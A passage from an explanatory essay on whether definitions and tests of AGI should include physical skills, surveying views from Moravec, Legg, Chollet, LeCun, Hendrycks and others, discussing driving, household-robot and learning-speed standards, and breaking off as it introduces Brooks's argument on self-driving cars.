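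In December 2024 Erdil used this account to forecast that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Mathematics has gone as he expected. McKinsey's estimates also show a gap, though not an enormous one. They suggest existing technology could in theory automate about two-thirds of nonphysical working hours in the US (44 of 65 percentage points) and just over a third of physical ones (13 of 35).

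Narayanan replies that nobody has tested the paradox by comparing how hard a broad sample of tasks is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers ignore the first kind as dull and the second as hopeless, so the tasks they discuss are bound to be easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning made rapid progress on it using ideas that mostly predated Moravec's book. A similar breakthrough in robotics could come at any time. Narayanan was less persuasive on the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. He wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as scientific research was still very much unsolved, but within the year models were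 proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

The paradox is therefore better as a description of AI engineering's history than as a law about it, and it gives only modest support to a physical test. An ability can be old and hard to copy without being part of intelligence. Digestion, for example, also evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and it is not something people expect of an AGI. Moravec's claim that reasoning depends on sensory and motor knowledge would come closer to justifying a physical requirement. But some models reason well without ever having moved anything, which is evidence against the claim unless they acquired that knowledge in some other way.

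### Grounding: learning by acting

Erdil points out that the human genome holds far too little information to set the strength of each of the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections. So evolution can only have supplied the brain's general design, a way of learning and some basic instincts. Each child has to learn the rest, and according to the grounding argument, children learn much of it by doing things.

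Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, draw on Linda Smith's 2005 "embodiment hypothesis", which holds that thinking develops through the body's interaction with its surroundings. For example, infants learn about physics by touching and handling objects, and about space by coordinating sight with movement. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, apply similar ideas to language models. They use "grounding" to mean connecting an abstract representation to the real thing it stands for, so that "heavy" is tied to weight as well as to other words. They argue that language models generally learn patterns but not the principles behind them, and that developers must address embodiment, grounding, causality and memory to reach human-level general intelligence.

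Action seems to matter most for learning about causes. Someone who only watches a kitchen sees that the lid rattles when the water boils, but cannot be sure which causes which. They could find out by taking the lid off and seeing whether the water still boils. The 2022 essayist made the related point that a system learning only from recordings of others does not find out what would have happened if it had acted differently. It also does not learn its own limits, as a surfer does by falling off.

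The essayist's other example was people who could see for the first time after surgeons removed their cataracts. Although they had spent their lives in a three-dimensional world, they struggled to understand spatial images. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the patients had handled objects since infancy and lacked practice at seeing rather than acting. Still, the example suggests that knowledge from one sense may not transfer to another, which is a reason to doubt that a model can learn to pour tea by reading about it.

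Language models are the main evidence against the grounding argument, because they went much further without bodies than its supporters expected. One reason may be that text contains the results of other people's actions. A recipe's warning that very hot water will kill the yeast is based on what happened when somebody tried it, and repair manuals and accident reports contain many more such results. Video adds a record of how things fall, bend and spill. Mumuni and Mumuni themselves describe language as one of the most effective ways to learn about the world. They also say that human senses and movements are not generally superior to those of other higher animals, and that many researchers attribute humans' cognitive advantage largely to language. These statements are hard to reconcile with treating a cat as the standard.

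Written records contain the least about skills that people cannot explain. A cook can tell by touch when dough is ready but may struggle to describe the feeling. Models also have trouble with some things that people can easily see, such as where the furniture parts go in *Flat-Pack Bench*, though more video training might fix that.

If the grounding argument is correct, a system needs physical experience at some point, either its own or perhaps another machine's. That does not mean the system must be able to drive or cook when it is tested, since a person who becomes paralysed does not forget what objects are like. If the argument is correct, systems without physical experience will also make particular mistakes about objects and causes. Examiners could look for many of those mistakes with questions on a screen. A physical task would help them find the rest, so here too it serves as evidence.

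### Resistance to rehearsal

A model may do well in a written exam because the questions, or others very like them, were in its training data. It is harder to prepare a machine for a stranger's kitchen, which was part of the appeal of the coffee test. The same difficulty explains why LeCun asks for Level 5 driving when Level 4 robotaxis already carry passengers. A company can study one city street by street, but not everywhere a person might drive.

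A physical test on a fixed course, though, can be as easy to rehearse as an exam. Moravec described factory robots that had worked faultlessly for years, but only on prearranged routes. Engineers had kept fixing the most frequent fault until only rare ones remained, and a blocked corridor or a moved bar code could still confuse the robots. In other buildings, customers sent back robots that had run perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs.

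Even testing a robot in a new setting measures only part of its generality. Wang and Sun distinguish between coping with new surroundings and coping with new tasks. GraspVLA, a robot model they discuss, can pick up objects under unfamiliar lighting, against new backgrounds and at different heights, but it can do nothing except grasp. On their five-level scale, where Level 1 is a single task and Level 5 is an all-purpose robot, they placed the robots of May 2025 between Levels 1 and 2, mainly because robots had improved more at handling new surroundings than at handling new tasks. A coffee robot that had practised in ten thousand kitchens might likewise make coffee in an unfamiliar one but be unable to make toast. A test of generality should therefore vary the task as well as the setting.

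Tests can also be new without being physical, since nobody can memorise the proof of an unsolved problem and ARC Prize's games are unfamiliar too. A strange kitchen adds disorder that no examiner designed, such as a drawer that sticks or coffee in a tin marked "flour", so it is a good test of whether a system can handle unplanned events. But Brooks's hospital planner would also have to handle them, without touching anything.

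## The case for judging thinking alone

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a machine that can do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do", and perhaps others too (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, 2023). "Cognitive" excludes physical tasks such as lifting and pouring, and "typically" sets the standard at ordinary people rather than geniuses.

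### Origins of the cognitive definition

Mark Gubrud was the first to use the term AGI, in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that could serve in operations "where a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Legg came up with it independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). In the book, which came out in 2007, Goertzel and his co-editor described AI systems that could solve "a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve new problems. Their description neither required physical work nor excluded it, and in 2012 Goertzel helped write a version of the coffee test.

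Legg arrived at his definition through mathematics. His 2008 thesis measured intelligence as performance across a huge range of environments, with more weight on simpler ones. How simple an environment is depends partly on which abstract computer is used to describe it, and there is no mathematical basis for choosing the right one. Legg eventually took human intelligence, in the sort of environment people live in, as the natural reference point, because people understand it and can see how much it has changed the world. This explains why humans are the standard, but not why only their cognitive abilities count, since living in that environment also takes physical skills such as climbing stairs and cooking.

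Legg would test for AGI with a large and varied set of cognitive tasks, then have critics search for something that people can typically do and the machine cannot. If they repeatedly failed to find anything, he would accept that the machine was probably AGI. He has since distinguished two levels of AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" can handle the cognitive tasks that most people perform, while "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, and neither level requires a body.

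### Physical ability in "Levels of AGI"

Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers also produced a rating scale in *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares nine definitions of AGI and sets out six principles that a good one should follow. One principle is to focus on cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones, and metacognitive tasks. Metacognitive abilities concern a system's own knowledge and thinking, such as learning a new task or recognising when to ask a person for help.

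The researchers treat metacognitive abilities as prerequisites for generality. They suggest that physical ability "increases a system's generality" but is not a prerequisite. Similarly, learning Portuguese makes a person more versatile, but we wouldn't say that someone who speaks only English lacks general intelligence. We would have more reason to say so of someone who could not learn anything new.

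The researchers' reasons for leaving out physical tasks are weak. They say that most definitions of AGI already concern non-physical tasks, and that machines' physical abilities seem to lag behind their non-physical ones. A supporter of the coffee test could cite the same lag as evidence that AGI has not arrived. The researchers also accept that a system may need a body to acquire the world knowledge required for some cognitive tasks. In that case, engineers might need robots to build AGI, but an examiner would still not have to test its physical abilities.

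The scale rates performance and generality separately. The examples in this table date from 2023.

| Performance | Compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots |
| 2. Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (spelling and grammar) | None |
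| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold (protein structures) | None |

To earn a rating, a system has to perform at that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may be far better at a few. ChatGPT got the lowest general rating because it was competent at short essays and simple coding but weaker at most other tasks, including mathematics. Mathematics has since become one of the leading models' best subjects, so the rating is out of date.

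On Google DeepMind's scale, a car that could drive itself anywhere would be narrow AI, however safely it drove, because driving is a single kind of task. Morris and colleagues expected a Level 5 vehicle, in SAE International's sense, to count as "Superhuman Narrow AI", or arguably as Virtuoso. (Unlike SAE's levels, Google DeepMind's describe how well a system performs.) The Level 5 car that LeCun says is missing would therefore not be AGI on this scale, and its absence does not count against a chatbot.

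The grid is stricter than the principle behind it. The researchers define the general column as a "wide range of non-physical tasks", so a chatbot that learned to drive, cook and prune roses would stay in the same cell, even if physical ability does add generality.

### A score based on human intelligence tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, replaced the loose phrase "cognitive tasks" with a list of ten areas. They define AGI as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The areas are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision,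 hearing and speed. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories.

The theory itself includes movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from it, of which ten are primary and six concern the senses, movement and specialised knowledge. Five of those six are psychomotor ability, psychomotor speed, touch, smell and kinesthetic ability (the sense of one's body's position and movement). Hendrycks and colleagues have no area for any of these five.

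The researchers left out motor skills and touch because they wanted to test the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". (An actuator is a motor or any other part that moves a machine.) That is a good reason to ignore a weak gripper, but not to ignore psychomotor ability. A surgeon and a first-year student have similar hands, and much of the difference in their skill lies in how the brain controls them. The researchers acknowledge the lack of kinesthetic abilities as a limitation. They associate these abilities with a rival theory, Howard Gardner's multiple intelligences, although the theory they used includes them too.

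The score still includes some of the thinking that movement requires. One sample question is about the path a zipper should follow to close a suitcase, another is about whether the events in a video are physically possible, and one task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. These items carry little weight. The mouse task is worth 1% of the score, and the zipper question shares 2% with several other kinds of visual puzzle.

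Adding movement as an eleventh area of equal weight would have lowered GPT-5's score only slightly, from 57% to about 52% (570 ÷ 11), assuming it scored zero in the new area. But a system with no motor skills could then score no higher than 91%, even with full marks in everything else, and so would not be AGI.

Gary Marcus, who had made cooking part of his bet with Musk, is a co-author of the paper. It uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

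Google DeepMind's list of cognitive abilities now includes movement. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg and Morris, divide cognition into ten faculties. One is "generation", the ability to produce outputs such as text, speech and actions, including control of "a body or robotic actuators". They distinguish carrying out an action from deciding which action to take. If a robot poured a drink clumsily, that would be a fault in generation, but pouring before a cup was in place would be a fault in planning.

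The researchers also hold that a system that lags behind people in any faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. It is less clear whether a system without motor control would lag in generation, because motor control is one of several items in that faculty and the researchers leave open how to combine the scores. In 2023 the same laboratory equated cognitive tasks with non-physical ones, so even people who want to judge thinking alone have not always defined it the same way.

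### The argument from disability

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued that language models were already AGI by reasonable standards. They suspected that critics who demand a body have a human-centred bias, one that people seem to apply only to AI. They wrote that people would consider an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and would say the same of a brain kept alive in a vat. Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not diminish his intelligence. They concluded that "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence", in a passage quoted by a reader in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Johnson, in the University of California's article about the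 *Nature* comment, reports another of their examples, that humans are no less intelligent for being unable to control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

Hawking is a weaker example than he seems, because his illness took away his movement but not his knowledge of how to move. He had steered a rowing boat as a student at Oxford. Someone who becomes paralysed after twenty years of driving still knows when to brake on ice and could tell another driver what to do. A chatbot has no body and may also lack that knowledge.

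People with severe paralysis from birth are a better example, because they have never practised pouring or steering. Many of them are plainly generally intelligent, so general intelligence cannot require moving things oneself, now or in the past. But most of them see, hear and feel, and other people act on their requests, so they still learn what happens when somebody tips a cup.

Will Conner, the reader who quoted the passage, objected that critics care less about whether a system has a body than about whether it gets feedback from its surroundings and adapts to it. He also noted that the alien and the brain in a vat are examples of intelligence, which may fall short of *general* intelligence. In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan (2026) offer an answer to the point about feedback. They define intelligence by four properties (motivation,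 prediction, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience) and argue that an agent in a digital environment could have all four. An agent that changes a program, sees it crash and tries something else is getting feedback without a body, though it may learn nothing about hot fat or wet roads.

Daniel Story, another reader, found a tension in the argument. Chen and colleagues start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. That definition uses humans as the standard, so it is odd to accuse critics of a human-centred bias for including human motor control. The octopus example has the same weakness, because the definition does not measure breadth against an octopus. "Almost all" allows exceptions, but the four researchers would need a reason to make motor control one of them.

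Examiners also know more about people than about AI systems. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on the same Daily Nous post, argued that knowing an answer came from an unaided human brain is relevant evidence and not a bias. He was writing about behaviour in general, but the reasoning also applies to movement. If a cure restored a paralysed woman's movement, everyone would expect her to learn to make coffee, because people with brains like hers do. Nobody has such background knowledge about a language model, so somebody would have to connect it to a robot to find out whether it could learn too.

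The disability argument therefore refutes a rule that AGI must move things, but not a rule that it must be able to *learn* to control a suitable machine once someone supplies one.

### Hands, motors and batteries

A dead battery or a weak hand can make a robot fail the coffee test, however good its software is. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded actuators and sensors to avoid this problem.

The hardware objection is much stronger against household tests than against driving tests. When a robot fails to fold a shirt, the cause may be its fingers. But an ordinary car's engine, brakes and steering are good enough for a teenager to drive it, so if software cannot drive the same car, those parts are not the problem. The cameras might be, but engineers can also give a car senses that people lack, such as the lidar Burnell and colleagues mention, which measures distance with laser light.

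Examiners can reduce the effect of a robot's hardware on its results by running the test in simulation, or by having a person teleoperate the same robot and comparing the results. Tests on a screen need similar care. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system with its built-in tools, and they admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. They respond by giving the human comparison group the same tools. Hardware is a reason to interpret a robot's failures cautiously, but it does not make physical tests worthless.

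### Tests that most people would fail

*If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* criticises definitions that require an AI to do anything that any human can do on a computer. "Any human" includes Einstein, so most people would fail such a test, even though it appears to ask only for ordinary human ability. The essayist thinks a definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person. One commenter objected that people who are far from average do all the interesting things humanity does, and that years of warnings about AGI concerned something much more capable. Another suggested using the median person after a month's training as the standard.

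In *no virginia agi is not imminent*, Marcus quotes a 2023 post in which Legg complained that some people wanted to set the bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it". Marcus replied that people expect more of machines. He would not buy a calculator that was merely better than the average human at arithmetic, because a calculator should be right every time.

The argument counts against MIRI's full list of vocational exams, which probably no single person could pass, and against Level 5 driving if the examiner demands expertise on every country's roads. It does not count against making coffee or clearing a table, which most adults can do. Since most adults cannot prove an unsolved theorem, household chores fit the word "typically" in Legg's definition better than research mathematics does, and only the word "cognitive" excludes the chores. Anyone who wants ordinary human ability to be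 the standard needs a separate reason for leaving out the many physical tasks that ordinary people do.

Even a test limited to cognitive tasks may still cover part of driving. Marcus's list of things that typical people still did better than machines in 2023 began with coping with unusual circumstances on the road. Working out why nobody is moving at a green light, for example, requires no physical control of the car, and an examiner could test it with a video.

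### The charge that the definition was narrowed

Leaving out physical work makes the label "AGI" easier to claim. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained about this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025. He said that when OpenAI started, AGI meant a system that could do any economically valuable task at least as well as a human. People later excluded physical work, which he called "a pretty major concession compared to the original definition". He guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is pure knowledge work, though he said he did not know the numbers. Dingel and Neiman's estimate of the work that people could do from home is much higher, but even by their figures, excluding physical work leaves out more than half of all US jobs and wages.

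Morris and colleagues doubted that OpenAI meant to include robots in its definition, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence, since a company can drop a line of research without redefining its goal, and Karpathy took part in the early discussions.

The main reply to Karpathy is that the cognitive definition is older than today's models. Morris and colleagues trace it to Legg and Goertzel, who began popularising the term AGI in 2001, two decades before ChatGPT. If they are right, nobody devised the definition to suit chatbots. The written record supports this less clearly. The 2007 book's description of AGI does not use the word "cognitive", and Legg's statement on the podcast dates from October 2023, when chatbots were already famous. Physical standards are just as old. Nilsson proposed his employment test in 2005 and Hall wrote the coffee protocol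 in 2009, so researchers could choose either kind of standard long before a language model could pass for general.

Marcus also accused Legg of moving the goalposts in 2023, but his complaint was about reliability. His own definition from the previous year called for "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", which he considered more demanding than beating untrained people most of the time. That definition did not require a body either, although one of the five tasks he proposed with it was cooking.

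Karpathy's criticism is fair to make of a company that sets out to build AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, then announces AGI based on desk work alone. It applies less to Legg and Goertzel, who did not define AGI by a list of jobs.

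## Two middle positions on how to judge AGI

The disability argument leaves open whether a general intelligence must be able to learn to control a machine. Some researchers hold that intelligence is the ability to learn. On their view, an examiner should measure how quickly a system learns to control an unfamiliar machine and disregard the machines it can already run. Others would keep two standards, one for thinking and one for physical work, and give each its own label.

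### Skill that developers can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building knowledge of the task into a system or by training the system on unlimited data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on built-in knowledge, and its makers learned how to build a chess program but little about human thought. OpenAI relied on data when it trained a program called Five on 45,000 years' worth of play at the video game Dota 2. Five beat top players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to win within days.

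When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are intelligent. Nobody is born knowing chess, so they must have learned it using a general ability. We can't make the same inference about a machine that acquired its skill in another way. Chollet concludes that a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how much new skill a system gains for a given amount of experience and prior knowledge. Roughly, each task contributes this amount to a system's score:

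skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that would do the task well enough.

- **Prior knowledge** is the share of that program that the system already contains before training.
- **Experience** is the relevant new information the system receives during training. Another mile of the same empty road adds nothing if the system has already learned everything the road can teach.
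- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the program that would still be missing if one had both the system's starting knowledge and the simplest program that handles the training examples perfectly. If the test roads call for nothing beyond what the training roads did, this is zero, and so is the score.

The full formula also weights each task by how much people value it, then averages over all the tasks in a chosen range. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given task. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests.

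Chollet also sorts systems by how much novelty they can handle.

| Tier | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases known in advance | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task | Software that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
| Broad | Unforeseen situations within one area of activity | A Level 5 car, or a robot that passes the coffee test |
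| Extreme | Entirely new tasks in unfamiliar areas | Humans, and possibly other intelligent species |

He reserves "general intelligence" for the top tier. Level 5 driving and the coffee test, the two best-known physical standards, are one tier below it, so passing either would show flexibility within one kind of activity but would not be enough for AGI.

Whether physical tasks are necessary depends on the range of tasks chosen, which Chollet says is subjective. His own benchmark consists of puzzles and has no physical tasks. The test-taker works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. He also thought that inborn reflexes and other low-level control of the body were too specific to matter, unless someone wanted to build an artificial human body.

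*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test built around such puzzles may measure skill at that kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Adding unfamiliar machines to the tasks would reduce this risk. The puzzles have at least confirmed that scores can hide large differences in efficiency. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, though the survey compares efficiency by cost, while Chollet's formula uses information.

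### The teenage driver

In his July 2026 reply to Wilson, LeCun (2026) asked for cars that, besides reaching Level 5, could learn to drive "in a few hours of practice like any teenager". He has made this comparison for years. In Martin Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), LeCun said that a teenager learns in 15 hours, while a car using the trial-and-error methods of the time would have to drive off cliffs 10,000 times before it learned not to. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives a figure of about 20 hours for the teenager, compared with millions or billions of labelled examples for the best driving systems.

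In *World Models* (2026), a talk in Zürich, LeCun said that with enough resources engineers could probably build a machine for almost any task, including driving. He then defined intelligence, much as Chollet does, as "the ability to learn to drive in about 20 hours". By that definition, a Level 5 car would not show intelligence if its makers had got there simply by spending enough on data. A car that learned in 20 hours to drive passably around one town would be better evidence, despite falling far short of Level 5.

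Suppose two systems drive equally well, but one learned from ten million miles of driving and the other from 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at 30 miles per hour. They would score the same on a road test but differently under Chollet's formula. A third system shows why the formula needs the term for difficulty. The numbers below are invented, and all three systems have a skill of 1.

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
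|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from ten million miles | 0.1 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.015 |
| Learned in 20 hours | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Programmed by engineers who foresaw almost everything | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An experience of 20 means that the slow learner was given 20 times as much relevant information as the finished driving program contains, because it kept failing to absorb what it was given. The fast learner scores 20 times higher. That gap is much smaller than the gap in miles, which is about 17,000 to 1, because a driver learns nothing new from most miles. The third system needed even less practice than the fast learner, but it scores lowest because its engineers had done nearly all the thinking beforehand.

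A high score on driving alone would not make the fast learner general, because Chollet's measure averages over many tasks. An examiner would also need to test it on other machines, such as a forklift or a sewing machine, and on chores. LeCun (2024) says in a slide that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes.

The comparison also needs a fixed standard of skill. A teenager with 20 hours of practice is still a novice, and novices crash more often than experienced drivers. Chollet's rule is to choose a skill level that both learners can reach and then count the experience each needed to reach it. It would be unfair to compare a teenager's first 20 hours with all the data a company used to make its cars safer than the average adult driver.

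### What the teenager already knows

A 17-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day has spent about 100,000 hours seeing, and most of that time also moving around and handling things. Twenty hours of driving adds 0.02% to that. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, describes teenagers as "fine-tuned on driving" after about two decades of general training. Comparing them with a network that has had no prior training is therefore unfair.

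The essayist supports this with a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, who removed clues that people normally use from a simple video game, for example by turning recognisable objects into plain blocks and disguising which ladders a player could climb. When they hid the main visual clues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20. Losing most of these clues had little effect on a learning program tested on a smaller, related game, because the program had never relied on them. Much of people's speed at the game came from what they already knew about objects and ladders.

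LeCun would accept much of this. In the Zürich talk he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model. He said this was why text alone would never produce human-like intelligence. But the estimate also weakens his comparison, because the figure of 20 hours excludes nearly everything the teenager has learned.

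The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the gap remains even after counting the teenager's earlier life. He estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, which is 100 million hours or more if the baseline is 100,000 waking hours. LeCun's figure of "millions of hours" of training data would make the ratio tens to one. The gap is probably real, but its size depends heavily on what one counts.

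Patel also points out that blind and deaf people receive much less sensory data and are just as intelligent. That is good evidence that general intelligence does not need large amounts of sensory data, but it has little bearing on learning to drive, for which years of seeing obviously help.

The researcher Steven Byrnes proposed a fairer comparison in a comment on the essay. A learning program would get the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos to watch and books to read, and then 30 hours in a real car. He said no existing algorithm could learn to drive at a human level this way. If one could, he argued, somebody would already have used it, because it would be much easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

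The essayist agreed that some ideas are missing but blamed much of the difficulty on the small computers in cars. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-learning system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That larger system would need over 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current hardware. Two years is about 17,500 hours, so even by this estimate the system would need hundreds of times more practice than the teenager.

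The objection therefore changes how an examiner should run the test, but it does not make learning speed meaningless. Like the teenager, the system may start with general knowledge, including any its developers can give it, but it must not have trained on the machine used in the test. The examiner then measures how much practice the system needs.

### Running an unfamiliar robot

Patel observes that a person can learn to teleoperate any humanoid robot or robot arm within hours. This suggests a stricter test than driving, in which a model must control a robot it has never trained on as well as a person teleoperating it for the first time.

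The person and the model would get the same camera views, controls and instructions, then attempt the same unfamiliar chores. A weak gripper would hinder both equally, which largely answers the hardware objection. The test is also consistent with the argument from disability, because the model would not need a body of its own.

The choice of robot strongly affects what the test measures. A model trained on fifty robot arms shows only local generalisation if it can control a slightly longer one. Chollet's standard requires a task that neither the system nor its developers have seen before, so the examiners would have to choose or build the robot after the developers had finished the model. An oddly shaped robot would be fairer than a humanoid, because people can guess how a humanoid's arm will move by thinking of their own. The examiners would also have to decide how much to penalise slow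 responses, since a model that plans perfectly but takes ten seconds per movement could load a dishwasher but not catch a falling plate.

Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that Chollet treats intelligence as a property of software, when success depends on the software, the hardware it runs on and the surroundings together. The same program can succeed in one body and fail in another. Bennett prefers to judge whole systems by how widely they can adapt, and would call a system AGI if it adapted at least as generally as a human scientist. If he is right, a result on one robot describes only that combination of model and robot. Testing the same model on many robots, with a human operator on each, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

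People on both sides have reason to accept the unfamiliar-robot test. Morris and colleagues don't require physical ability, but they treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality. The 2022 essay that called embodiment indispensable described a model much like one that would pass this test. Some recent experiments come close to the test. However, a model could fail it and still be an excellent scientist or lawyer.

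### Replacing AGI with adaptability

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague, 2026) proposes dropping the term AGI and making Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence the goal. A system has it if it can adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. The paper proposes measuring progress by how fast a system learns new tasks.

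Goldfeder and colleagues' main reason is that humans are not general either. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program. They argue that humans seem general because people do not notice the countless problems they cannot solve. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain given enough time, memory and data could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

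Both claims can be true, but neither establishes whether AGI must be able to drive. The definition of adaptability is more relevant to that question, because "any task humans can do" includes physical tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues also criticise Hassabis's definition of AGI for apparently leaving out physical tasks such as walking.

They do not want one system to do everything, though, and write that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. It is unclear whether a single system must be able to learn both jobs or whether developers could meet the standard with a collection of specialists. A collection would have the "big switch statement" problem that Adams and colleagues described. They also leave open how to decide which tasks are useful and whether to measure "speed" in hours, examples or computing power. For example, a system that practises in a fast simulation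 might learn to drive overnight but need a million simulated miles to do so.

### Splitting the term

The other compromise is to specify which kind of AGI one means. Wang and Sun define embodied AGI as embodied AI that interacts in a human-like way and performs "diverse, open-ended real-world tasks" as well as people do. They describe five levels of progress toward it.

| Level | What the robot can do | What novelty it can handle |
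|---|---|---|
| 1 | One task, such as grasping | New surroundings |
| 2 | A sequence of simple actions, such as grasping and then cutting | Similar tasks |
| 3 | Very different kinds of task, while reacting to changes | A limited range of task types |
| 4 | A broad range of tasks, using an understanding of physical laws | Tasks it has never met |
| 5 | Most everyday human needs, with human-like social understanding | Tasks it has never met |

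Although self-driving cars inspired these levels, the numbers do not match SAE International's. Wang and Sun compare their Level 3 to motorway driving that a person monitors, which SAE would call Level 2. Their Level 4 still involves a little human intervention, unlike SAE's.

"Physical AGI" is a broader label. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines physical AI as systems that perceive, model and act on the physical world through continuous feedback. It treats physical AGI as the ultimate goal of progress from narrow automation to more general systems. The applications it discusses include factories, infrastructure and scientific experiments as well as robots, and its chapter on physical AGI covers groups of machines working together. A system that ran a city's traffic might therefore count as a step towards physical AGI without resembling a person.

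Separate labels would let Brockman and LeCun agree on more. They could say that a model had reached cognitive AGI and that no system had reached physical AGI, and then argue about the evidence for each. A building firm and a law firm would also know from the labels which announcement concerned them.

But the two abilities are hard to separate. Wang and Sun's top level requires reasoning, conversation and even self-awareness, so a robot that reached it would also have most of what people mean by cognitive AGI. A robot that cleaned any house perfectly but could not hold a conversation would qualify for neither label. If the grounding argument is right, thinking also depends on physical experience, and a system without any would have gaps in its thinking.

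The two labels also don't settle what "AGI" means without an adjective, or whether a single system must earn both. If "AGI" alone comes to mean cognitive ability, physical work becomes an optional extra, which is what Karpathy complained about. Always using an adjective would avoid this, but a company announcing AGI has little reason to add one.

### Four questions of fact

Definitions alone cannot tell anyone how to judge a particular car, robot or model. That also depends on four questions of fact:

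- **What does driving require?** If a narrow system can drive almost anywhere, even a Level 5 car would be weak evidence of general intelligence. If rare situations demand broad understanding, it would be much stronger evidence.
- **What is self-driving software?** A model that learned about the world first and driving later would be closer to LeCun's teenager than a system trained only to drive.
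- **What can robots do in unfamiliar homes and gardens?** The answer shows how far away physical AGI is, and whether robots are learning new tasks or only coping with new rooms.
- **Can general-purpose models operate machines?** If a model trained mainly on text and images can quickly learn to run an unfamiliar robot, those who judge thinking alone and those who require physical competence could reach the same verdict on it. If it cannot, they will still have to choose between their definitions.

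## Whether driving needs general intelligence

In May 2019 Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who imagined the elder care robot, used self-driving cars to argue that AGI was a long way off. Brooks's argument in *AGI Has Been Delayed* runs as follows:

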